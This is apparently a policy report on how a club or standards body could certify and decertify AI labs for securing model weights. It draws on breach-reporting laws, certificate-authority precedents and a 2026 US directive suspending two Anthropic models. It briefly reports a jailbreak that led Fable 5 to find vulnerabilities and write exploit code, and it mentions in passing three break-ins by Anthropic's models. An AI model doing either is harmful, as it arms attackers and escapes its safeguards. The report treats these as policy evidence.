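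Copying can go unnoticed for a long time even at a company with excellent security. In May 2022, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers into a notes application on his work laptop, converting them to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. Google did not discover this until December 2023, after he had founded a company in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Documents are much smaller than weights and easier to smuggle out, but Ding was the kind of insider that ASL-3 does not cover.

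A lab might also recognise its stolen model by the way it answers questions. This works only if the thief lets other people use the model, and an intelligence service probably would not. A resemblance also doesn't prove that the weights were stolen, because the distillation campaigns that eSecurity Planet describes can produce a model that behaves like Claude or GPT without access to them.

In 2024 Anthropic planned to install fake model weights in its systems as bait. No employee has a legitimate reason to open them, so any attempt is suspicious, although an insider who knows which files are real can avoid them. A club could do more by requiring labs to log every access to the weights and to keep the logs for at least a year in a place that the labs' own administrators cannot alter. If the club also treated missing logs as a lapse, an inspector could penalise a lab for being unable to show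 what had happened, without having to prove a theft.

### What the new laws require

US states have started to require incident reports from AI developers, but California's law does not cover most thefts of weights. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them, only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model without causing such harm, the developer would have no duty under this law to report it.

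| Rule | Is theft of weights reportable? | Deadline | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only if it causes death or injury | 15 days | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably the same condition | 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | Probably the same condition | – | Every year from 2028 |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Yes, with or without injury | 5 days | Depends on the developer's circumstances |

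New York's legislature originally passed a broader 2025 bill that counted the theft of weights as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's, apparently including the injury condition. The main remaining advantage is faster reporting, since developers must report within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

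SB 53 is more useful against lapses. Large developers are legally required to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to do what they publish. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. But a lab can reduce its liability by promising less, and the law does not require an outsider to check compliance.

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits could find missing controls before any theft, which none of the reporting rules can do. Their value will depend largely on the standard auditors apply. If they only compare a lab's conduct with its own published framework, a lab that promises little could pass despite having worse security than a more ambitious lab that fails.

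To close the gap in reporting, Anthropic (2026) has proposed federal rules that would require labs to report any theft of a covered model's weights within 15 days, whether or not anyone was hurt. The 15 days would start once a lab had facts that gave it a reasonable belief that a theft had occurred, so it could not delay by leaving its investigation unfinished. Labs would also have to tell the government what kinds of weaknesses their penetration tests had found and whether they had fixed them. The proposal includes channels for labs to warn one another about distillation.

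### Revocation comes too late for stolen weights

A lab cannot recall or disable a stolen copy of its weights, so expelling the lab after a theft protects only what the thief does not yet have. The club can stop sharing new models and secrets with the lab, which matters if the intruder is still inside its network. Expulsion may also frighten the other members into improving their defences.

Early warning can limit the damage from a theft. If the other members learn how the thief got in, they can check their own systems for the same weakness. Governments can prepare for attacks that use the stolen model without its safeguards. If the model is good at finding software flaws, companies can use their own copies or rivals' models to find and fix those flaws first. The victim is usually the only member that can give this warning, so the others need its cooperation when they have most reason to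 be angry with it.

### The incentive to hide a breach

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of employees' discussions about its technology. Executives told staff that April but did not inform the public or the FBI, reportedly because they believed the hacker had taken no customer data and was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. OpenAI did not belong to a club that could expel it, and the threat of expulsion would have given it another reason not to disclose the breach.

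Suppose reporting a breach costs a lab *R*, hiding it and being found out costs *P*, and the chance of being found out is *s*. A lab that considers only its own costs reports the breach if:

***R* ≤ *s* × *P***

If the club expels members for a breach whether or not they report it, a lab loses as much by reporting as by being caught hiding the breach, so it will report only if it is certain to be found out. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the lab will report only if doing so costs it no more than a tenth of what being caught would cost. If membership is worth $500 million to the lab and the legal penalty for hiding a breach is $1 million, the limit is about $50 million. Removing the legal penalty would lower that limit by just $100,000. Doubling the chance of discovery, for example by rewarding whistleblowers, would raise it to about $100 million.

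Part of *R* is outside the club's control, because customers may leave, journalists will write about the breach, and politicians will ask why it happened. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed its models' three break-ins. A congressman then sent it letters demanding more information, and its August risk report brought critical headlines. A more secretive company might have avoided both. thezvi was alarmed by parts of the August report but praised the company for revealing things it did not have to. If the publicity alone would cost more than $50 million, the lab in this example would not report a breach even if the club forgave it completely.

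#### Leniency for those who report

The usual remedy is to treat members leniently if they report a breach promptly and severely if they hide it. American aviation has used a version of this since the 1970s. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it to NASA within ten days can generally avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection excludes crimes and pilots who have broken the rules in the previous five years. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns, and has received well over a million reports. This shows that people will report their own mistakes when a separate organisation receives the reports and they can keep their licences, though not how many mistakes they still hide.

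Leniency has also helped against price-fixing cartels, whose members have reason to keep quiet. In 1993 the US Justice Department strengthened its offer of immunity to the first member to confess. The economist Nathan Miller found that discoveries of cartels rose soon afterwards and then fell below their earlier level, which suggests that the policy first exposed cartels and then discouraged new ones. But each cartel member fears that another will confess first, whereas a hacked lab may be the only organisation besides the thief that knows about the breach, so it has less need to hurry. The club could create some of that pressure by rewarding the first employee to report a concealed breach.

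Severe penalties for concealing a theft work best if they apply to individuals as well as companies. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign non-disclosure agreements while US regulators were investigating an earlier breach. New management disclosed the theft a year later, and in 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the investigation. A security chief at an AI lab who remembers that case might insist on reporting a theft even if the company would gain by hiding it.

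Leniency toward labs that report losing their weights could reward carelessness, since a lab could neglect its security and escape punishment by confessing. The club can limit this by still applying the ordinary penalty, perhaps at a reduced rate, if inspectors find that the lab had ignored a required control. A lab that met the standard would keep its certificate even if a foreign intelligence service stole its weights.

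The club cannot sensibly send new weights to a lab that may have an intruder in its network, but if it suspends the lab, other members will see that reporting a breach led to a loss of access. The suspension should therefore be narrow and end automatically once an outside inspector confirms the repairs. The lab should keep receiving warnings about attacks during the suspension, because it needs them more than any other member.

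Members also have to believe the promise of leniency. After a serious theft, the club's leaders will be under pressure to expel somebody, and the lab that reported is the easiest target. The club could give the decision to an independent body bound by rules written in advance, and have a separate office receive the reports, as NASA receives safety reports from pilots. Anonymity would protect labs less well than it protects pilots, because there are so few frontier labs that the others could probably guess which one had reported.

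## Certification among AI labs: comparative studies and private precedents

No organisation yet certifies how well AI labs guard their weights, but three of the largest labs are planning a standards body that might. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The labs want to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), as it is provisionally named, by early 2027 and run it without government supervision, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese summary of press reports. SAFA would turn the labs' voluntary safety and security promises into detailed standards, set rules for reporting incidents and decide who is qualified to audit a lab.

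The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers. Thomas (2026), who proposed an AI version of FINRA in April, wanted the federal government to supervise it. The labs also wanted federal oversight at first, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Leaving the government out makes expulsion a much weaker penalty. US law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop that trading. A lab that SAFA expelled could keep selling its models unless somebody else refused to deal with it.

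### What RAND compared

Mitch and colleagues looked for lessons in American security regimes outside AI. They say they reviewed seven, but one table lists eight: chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified contracting, defence contractors' unclassified data, FedRAMP, health records and payment cards. A later table comparing the regimes leaves out FedRAMP.

They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, mainly about which security controls labs find difficult and how the government could help. Few of the 17 were current lab employees, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk while a new administration was settling in. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what labs need than of how labs would react to a threat of decertification.

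Mitch and colleagues found that regulators across the regimes use sanctions sparingly. Regulators usually give an offender time to fix problems, and seem to reserve punishment for serious, repeated or wilful violations. The researchers conclude that sanctions work more through deterrence than through regular use. That may be right, since expulsions in Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment became rare once players had learned to contribute. But sanctions are also rare when a regulator is too weak to impose them. The health department's investigative staff shrank by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, while breaches and complaints rose substantially. Mitch and colleagues could not establish which regimes produce the best security, so it is unclear whether deterrence or weak regulators explain why sanctions are rare.

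### Three designs for AI

The researchers then sketched three regimes for AI labs. The most demanding would need a new law. An institute in the Commerce Department would set standards for developers and supervise most closely those whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A lab that failed an inspection would get a corrective action plan, with perhaps 30 days to repair a critical failure and 90 days for a moderate one. If it missed the deadline, fines could start at $100,000 and rise to $10 million plus $5 million a day, capped at perhaps 2 per cent of annual revenue. The institute could also stop the lab from training or releasing new frontier models. That would limit future losses better than removing a certificate, because a careless lab would stop producing new weights that could be stolen.

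A second design would extend FedRAMP to AI developers. Federal agencies can already use some models through authorised cloud services, but the labs do not have to apply the full set of controls to the systems they use to develop those models. The extension would close this gap for labs that want federal business. But for Secret and Top Secret data, it would require the equivalent of SL5, which no lab can yet meet, so the government would have to either keep AI away from that data or waive its own rule.

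In the industry-led design, committees that include the leading developers would write the standards and review reports from outside auditors. Government officials could attend but not vote, and a neutral panel would hear disputes. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the body's decisions.

| Design | Main checks | Steps towards revocation | RAND's rating of likely compliance |
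|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory standards | Inspections, government penetration tests, incident reports within 72 hours, whistleblowers | Corrective action plan, fines, then suspension of training or release | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Outside assessment, regular scans, renewal after about two years | Corrective action plan, a ban on new federal work, then loss of authorisation | Medium |
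| Industry certification | Self-assessment, outside audit, scans, incident reports | Corrective action plan, then suspension or decertification, with public disclosure | Medium-low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The audits of health-care providers showed that a legal duty does not guarantee compliance, so the "high" rating assumes that Congress would pay for enough inspectors. Industry-led standards can have gaps. A review of the electricity industry's cybersecurity standards found that they did not fully cover the best practices recommended by a leading standards organisation. But government rules can become outdated, as with the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, which officials had not updated in more than a decade.

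### Payment cards and the power to enforce

Mitch and colleagues doubt that an industry body could discipline AI labs. They argue that even in industry-led regimes, enforcement "still depends on government-authorized powers", citing electricity and payment cards. Electricity supports the claim, since the industry's standards body could not penalise offenders until Congress let it. But the researchers name no law, order or regulation that authorises the payment card regime, as they do for every other regime in their comparison. They name only the industry's own standards council, so the payment card example does not support their claim.

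The card networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, enforce the security standard for card data through a chain of contracts. A shop that wants to take cards signs a contract with a bank, and the bank has a contract with the network. If the shop loses customers' card data, the network can charge the bank, which then recovers the money from the shop. In 2013 the shoe retailer Genesco sued Visa over more than $13 million that its banks had paid Visa and then collected from Genesco. A bank can also stop handling a shop's card payments. The shop may then struggle to find another bank, because Mastercard runs a database of merchants that banks have dropped.

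The card networks can also discipline the companies that process payments for shops. In 2005 hackers broke into one of these companies, CardSystems, and exposed up to 40 million accounts. CardSystems had been keeping card data that the networks' rules barred it from storing. That July, Visa and American Express announced that CardSystems could not process their payments after October, and its owners soon sold the business.

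Visa treated Heartland, a much larger processor, more gently. In January 2009 Heartland disclosed a theft that prosecutors later put at about 130 million card numbers. Visa removed it from the list of compliant processors in March but let it keep processing payments on probation. Visa relisted it less than two months later, after a new assessment. Heartland later introduced stronger encryption, though the cost of the breach alone gave it reason enough to do so.

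The card industry's checks are fallible too. Heartland passed an assessment the year before it disclosed the theft. Mitch and colleagues cite tests in which some of the scanning tools that companies use to show compliance did not consistently detect known vulnerabilities. Some companies therefore got certificates despite serious weaknesses.

Governments still matter because courts enforce the contracts, but no law gave Visa special authority to police shops. It can police them because most shops would lose too much business if they refused cards.

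### How browsers expel certificate authorities

Web browsers offer a closer precedent for decertification. When somebody visits a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate showing that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser maker keeps a list of the authorities it trusts. If Google removes an authority from Chrome's list, Chrome users who visit sites with that authority's certificates see a full-page warning, so the sites have to get certificates from another authority. The authorities and browser makers write the industry's basic rules together, but each browser maker decides which authorities stay on its list.

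#### DigiNotar

In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 200 fraudulent certificates for over 20 internet domains, including Google's. Anyone holding such a certificate could impersonate the real site. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, acted within days of learning of the problem. Its *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for removing DigiNotar completely: DigiNotar had discovered some of the fraud six weeks earlier without telling Mozilla, its missing logs made it impossible to know how many fraudulent certificates existed, and somebody was already using them. DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of September, according to Virus Bulletin's *Diginotar declared bankrupt* (2011).

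Earlier that year another authority, Comodo, had also issued fraudulent certificates. It reported them immediately, and Mozilla blocked them but kept Comodo on its list. An AI club would need similar leniency to encourage reporting. Comodo's larger size may also have helped it, since removing it would have disrupted many more websites.

The Dutch government, which used DigiNotar for many of its sites, asked Mozilla to exempt the certificates issued under a government programme. The government's security team believed the hacker had not reached that part of the business. Mozilla agreed, then ended the exemption within the week, after a government audit led officials to withdraw the assurance. A government that relied on an insecure AI lab might ask for a similar exemption, and an audit might take longer.

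Removal was also less complete than it looked. *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing* (2020) found that some software was at risk of accepting DigiNotar's certificates for up to two years after the browsers had removed DigiNotar, because another authority had vouched for it in 2007. The study describes similar gaps at other authorities. An expelled AI lab might likewise regain access through a member that still trusted it.

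#### Symantec

Symantec was much harder to remove, because in January 2015 it accounted for more than 30 per cent of valid certificates. In March 2017 Google reported that an investigation that began with 127 suspect certificates had grown to cover at least 30,000. Symantec had also let at least four other organisations issue certificates without supervising them properly. Symantec insisted that only 127 certificates were suspicious, according to Terms.Law's *Google Will Reject Symantec's SSL Certificates* (2017).

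Google proposed shortening the life of Symantec's certificates in stages. It did not think it could remove Symantec at once, because too many sites would have stopped working properly and people who saw constant warnings would have learned to ignore them. The final plan was considerably milder than Google's proposal (Böck, 2017, *Symantec sells certificate business to DigiCert*).

Under *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (Google, 2017), Chrome would reject any certificate that Symantec's old systems issued after 1 December 2017. It would also reject the oldest existing certificates starting in April 2018, and all the rest starting in October 2018. Instead of rebuilding its systems, Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake in DigiCert.

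Even this schedule was too fast for some websites. In July 2018, 3.5 per cent of the million most popular sites were still using certificates that browsers were about to reject, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use*. By October the figure was still well over 1 per cent, although DigiCert was offering free replacements. Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* explains that it postponed its final step because too many Firefox users would have seen errors, and admits that the delay left users at additional risk.

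#### Entrust

Entrust's case is the closest of the three to pure decertification, because Google did not accuse the company of letting in an attacker. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) describes six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. On 27 June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates in November. Certificates issued before then would keep working until they expired, which gave customers time to switch providers.

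Nelson (2025) reports in *Bringing Stability to an Uncertain World* that Mozilla and Apple also decided to reject new Entrust certificates. Nelson works for DigiCert, which was trying to win Entrust's customers. He writes that Entrust first tried to stay in the market by selling certificates issued under the name of SSL.com, an authority the browsers still trusted. Entrust (2025) announced in January that it had sold its public certificate business to another competitor, Sectigo.

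| | DigiNotar, 2011 | Symantec, 2017–18 | Entrust, 2024 | Heartland, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard breached | Duty to prevent and report fraudulent certificates | Industry rules on checking who controls a site | Industry rules and its own promises to improve | Card industry's data security standard |
| Who decided | Each browser maker | Browser makers, on an agreed timetable | Google, joined by Mozilla and Apple | Visa |
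| Time until access ended | Days | About 21 months from the first public complaint | Four and a half months, for new certificates only | Off the list in two months, but it kept processing payments |
| Change in conduct | None; it went bankrupt | Sold the business | Sold the business | Repaired its security and returned |
| Cost to the rest of the club | Dutch government sites needed new certificates | Many thousands of sites had to replace certificates | Small, because old certificates still worked | Small |

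None of the three authorities repaired its systems and won back the browsers' trust. For years, the threat of removal had failed to make Symantec and Entrust follow the rules. Removing them still protected web users, because more trustworthy companies took over the work. Decertifying an AI lab would not automatically provide the same protection, because a lab that loses its customers still has its weights.

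These cases show that private companies can decertify a powerful member without special powers from a government. But browser makers can do without any one certificate authority, while every authority needs them to stay in business. SAFA's founders would have no such leverage over one another. Mitch and colleagues' claim is therefore too broad, although their doubts about an AI body may still be justified. Such a body needs either legal powers or the help of someone who controls what the labs need.

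### What labs could withhold from one another

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Access to this information is already a benefit that members could lose. Mitch and colleagues see the Forum as a possible foundation for a certification body, though not yet a large enough one.

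Excluding a lab from this exchange would harm everyone's defences, and it may also be too weak a penalty to change the lab's behaviour. Interviewees complained to Mitch and colleagues that government threat information is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and the researchers warn that a security team can receive more than it can process. Reports from other labs may be more useful because labs face similar attackers, but nobody has published an estimate of their value.

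Joint testing gives a club even less leverage. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. A lab excluded from such an exchange could hire outside testers, and it might prefer not to have a competitor looking for faults in its models.

Cloud providers have more to withhold because Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell other companies' models through their cloud marketplaces. They could refuse to list any model whose developer lacked a security certificate, which would put them in a similar position to the browser makers. Large customers such as banks could demand the same certificate in their contracts.

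Insurers could charge an uncertified lab more, or refuse to cover it. They can adjust premiums in small steps, which makes the penalty more credible than expulsion, and they lose money if they misjudge a lab's security. But liability insurance pays only for harm the lab is legally responsible for. If a foreign intelligence service used stolen weights in an attack, the victims might never learn which lab had lost them. Losing certification would also be expensive if a legislature gave certified labs some protection from lawsuits, but that again requires government power.

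### What a marketplace ban would achieve

The compliance condition shows how much depends on the cloud providers acting together. Suppose a lab makes $1 billion a year in profit through three cloud marketplaces. If all three dropped it, the lab could recover $600 million a year by selling directly, so it would lose $400 million a year. If only one dropped it, most customers would buy through the other two, and the lab would lose $50 million a year. A moderate security standard costs $100 million a year beyond what the lab would spend for its own benefit, and a strict standard costs $300 million. These figures are invented. As before, the club detects a lapse in half of the years in which one exists, and the lab values next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's.

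| What the lab would lose | Value a year | Yearly cost of the standard | Lowest chance of removal, once caught, that makes compliance worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three marketplaces | $400 million | $100 million | 7% |
| All three marketplaces | $400 million | $300 million | 67% |
| One marketplace | $50 million | $100 million | No chance is high enough |
| Threat warnings from the other labs | $20 million | $100 million | No chance is high enough |

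On these numbers, a joint ban could enforce the moderate standard even if the marketplaces removed only one in ten of the labs they caught. To enforce the strict standard, they would have to remove a much larger share, and do it quickly. If removal took 21 months, as Symantec's did, even certain removal would persuade the lab to spend only about 68 per cent of the value of access, less than the 75 per cent that the strict standard costs.

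The cloud providers may be unwilling to act. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each would lose money by removing a lab it partly owns. Google also competes with both labs.

### Antitrust limits

Competitors who agree not to deal with another company risk breaking antitrust law, even if they say they are protecting the public. In 1961 the US Supreme Court allowed a manufacturer of gas burners to sue an industry association that had refused to approve its product. The manufacturer alleged that competitors had influenced the tests, and that gas companies would not supply gas for burners without the association's seal. An AI certificate that cloud providers required would work in much the same way.

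In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a cooperative of office-supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that this would be automatically unlawful only if there was evidence that, for example, the cooperative had market power or controlled something essential to competition. For a security club, decertification works best when members cannot manage without the benefit they would lose, but that is also when a court would be most suspicious. The club would have a better defence if it published its standard in advance, used outside auditors and allowed appeals.

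A company that decides alone whom to trust has much more freedom than companies that decide together. Browser makers normally decide alone, but Markham (2017), in *Mozilla’s Plan for Symantec Roots*, writes that several of them had reached a "consensus proposal" on the Symantec timetable. Symantec sold its certificate business and, as far as is publicly known, never asked a court whether that agreement was lawful, so the case is an encouraging precedent for cloud providers but gives them little legal protection.

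The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. Mitch and colleagues want Congress to make clear that the act covers AI labs. That would help the Frontier Model Forum share warnings, but it would not let the labs jointly boycott a lab that failed an audit.

Congress could give a supervised body stronger protection, as it has done for FINRA, but this might slow expulsions. In November 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from using a fast-track procedure to expel a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private body probably could not use such power without government review.

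### When the member is a leading lab

Giving competitors a vote on one another's certificates invites abuse. In the 1970s, people linked to the leading maker of a boiler safety device used their senior positions on an engineering society's code committee to produce a letter suggesting that a new competitor's device was unsafe. Salespeople then showed the letter to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982. Officers of an AI certification body could similarly harm a rival lab by interpreting a vague security requirement strictly for that lab and leniently for their own.

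The browser makers also had interests in the market they were policing. Google had launched its own certificate authority in January 2017, two months before it proposed action against Symantec, and Mozilla had helped to found a free one. They could answer suspicions of bias with public evidence, since much of the argument about Symantec took place on open mailing lists. An AI club could not safely publish the details of a lab's weak defences, so it would need outsiders whom all the labs trusted to see the evidence and decide. FINRA's board, for example, has more public members than industry members.

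Competitors might also be too lenient. With only three founding labs, each would know that the precedent it set could soon apply to itself. If SAFA expelled one, it would lose a third of its founders and presumably much of its budget. Customers who kept using the expelled lab's models would learn that they could do without the certificate.

Symantec's removal shows that even a large member can be removed if other companies can take over its customers. SAFA could make action against a leading lab less disruptive by using the method that browsers used with Entrust. It would refuse to certify the lab's next model but leave the current certificate in place until it expired, so no customer would have to switch overnight. The current weights would remain as exposed as before, but the lab would have to improve its security before it could sell its next model with a certificate.

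## Allied states: the record of governments granting and withdrawing AI access

The United States government can legally forbid American companies to supply chips or models to anyone abroad, a power that a standards body run by AI labs would lack. In January 2025 it wrote rules offering chips and models to countries and companies willing to meet security conditions, but it never enforced them. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of two leading models, for reasons unrelated to how well America's allies guard their secrets.

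### The AI diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. It is the closest any government has come to writing rules for an AI access club. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg says the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving the best American models and large clusters of chips to those who accepted safety and security conditions.

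Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* summarises the rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, were exempt from the limits on chips. About 120 other countries could import only a capped amount, and adversaries such as China and Russia could import none. A country in the middle tier could double its cap by agreeing to align its export controls and technology security with those of the United States. The United States was thus offering more access in return for better security, though a country's starting tier depended on its relations with Washington, not on an inspection.

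The rule also restricted model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that it covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that BIS would by default refuse licences to export them. Companies from the 18 allies had an exception, and weights that a developer had already published were exempt. The rule text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* shows that the control also applied to some weights produced outside the United States.

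Data-centre operators could apply for a version of validated end-user status, the site-by-site approval that the chip plants in China had held. One kind let companies from the United States and its closest allies build in most of the world, and another let other companies build in a single named country. The rule set security conditions that borrowed heavily from FedRAMP's requirements for high-impact cloud services. The baseline security duties were due to begin on 15 January 2026, according to the legal news service JD Supra, and BIS's page on the rule also allowed an extra year for some of the conditions. The government stopped enforcing the rule eight months before that date, so no operator ever had to meet the duties or could lose its status for failing them.

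#### When the weight control ended

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The rule was still legally in effect in May 2026, though many accounts treat it as having ended with the announcement. GAO, Congress's audit office, made that finding in a legal decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), citing the provision on model weights in the April 2026 text of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the decision, the department itself said that the framework would stay in the code until it had completed a new rule.

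GAO also concluded that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. BIS had sent a replacement to the White House's regulatory reviewers on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

The control on model weights ended on 19 November 2026, when a new rule formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule and deleted the export category for weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Other deletions included the data-centre status and the country caps, according to an investment newsletter (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026).

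| Period | Weight control in the regulations? | Enforced? |
|---|---|---|
| January to mid-May 2025 | Yes | No, because compliance was not yet due |
| Mid-May 2025 to 18 November 2026 | Yes | No, by policy |
| From 19 November 2026 | No | No |

The United States therefore has no standing export control specifically for model weights. It can still restrict a particular company by letter, as it did to Anthropic while the old control remained in the regulations but was not enforced.

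### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

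*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, Americans included. To suspend one ally's access without risking a shutdown for everyone, a government needs a supplier that already knows which customers belong to that ally.

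#### The reported trigger

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models and found that all of them, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

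Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the finding look minor. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's order was prompted by a weakness in safeguards that its own experts considered strong.

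The government's side is harder to establish because it did not publish the order, as Just Security noted at the time. Reuters saw a copy and reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report on the same letter, says Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The two reports are compatible if Lutnick cited the danger the law requires but offered no facts to support it. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, adds that reviewers at the National Security Agency had also raised concerns, so the government may have had evidence it never shared.

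#### How access returned

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Selected security partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Listed US organisations |
| 30 June | Order lifted | Order lifted; Anthropic still arranging access for international partners |
| 1 July | Users worldwide | Access restored |

The letter of 26 June allowed organisations named in an annex, and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. A French engineer at an American company named in the annex could therefore use the model, while the French government's cyber defenders could not.

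Anthropic changed its conduct quickly. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. It promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about misuse. On the same day as the partial return, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. It did so at the administration's request, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. The request alone might have been enough to persuade OpenAI, but the company had also just seen what could happen when a release worried the government.

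This is strong evidence that a government can make a lab under its jurisdiction act within days, but much weaker evidence that the action improved security, since less capable models could already do what the new classifier was blocking.

### Why no ally was decertified

No allied government had failed a security standard. The order treated a British bank and a Russian intelligence agency alike because both were foreign. Regaining access depended on negotiations between the Commerce Department and one American company, so no ally could have regained it by repairing its networks or vetting its staff.

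The episode looks more like decertification if Anthropic is treated as the member. The government objected to a weakness in a safeguard, Anthropic repaired it, and access returned. Wingrove and Metz report that officials had told the company they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their concerns. But there was no published standard for how well a model must resist jailbreaks, and Anthropic says no model can resist them perfectly. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. The alleged fault also concerned misuse of the service, and nobody suggested that the weights could be stolen.

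The letter that ended the dispute in effect made Anthropic's access to foreign customers subject to continuing conditions. It records Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane quotes a passage in which the department reserves the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances change or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The letter does not define a failure or provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic therefore cannot know exactly what would cause it to lose access again.

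The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The diffusion rule would not have supported the order either, because it covered model weights, which Fable 5's users never received. An American customer with employees in Canada sued, and on 18 June the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) released a bipartisan letter asking whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires. The government withdrew the order 12 days later.

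### What the cut-off taught allies

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world, though nobody has published a measurement of that loss. The more lasting effect was probably on planning. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes, as many foreign governments must have, that an ally can lose a frontier model overnight if Washington wishes. European leaders met President Trump and the heads of AI labs at a G7 summit in France that month, but according to RUSI they did not discuss the directive.

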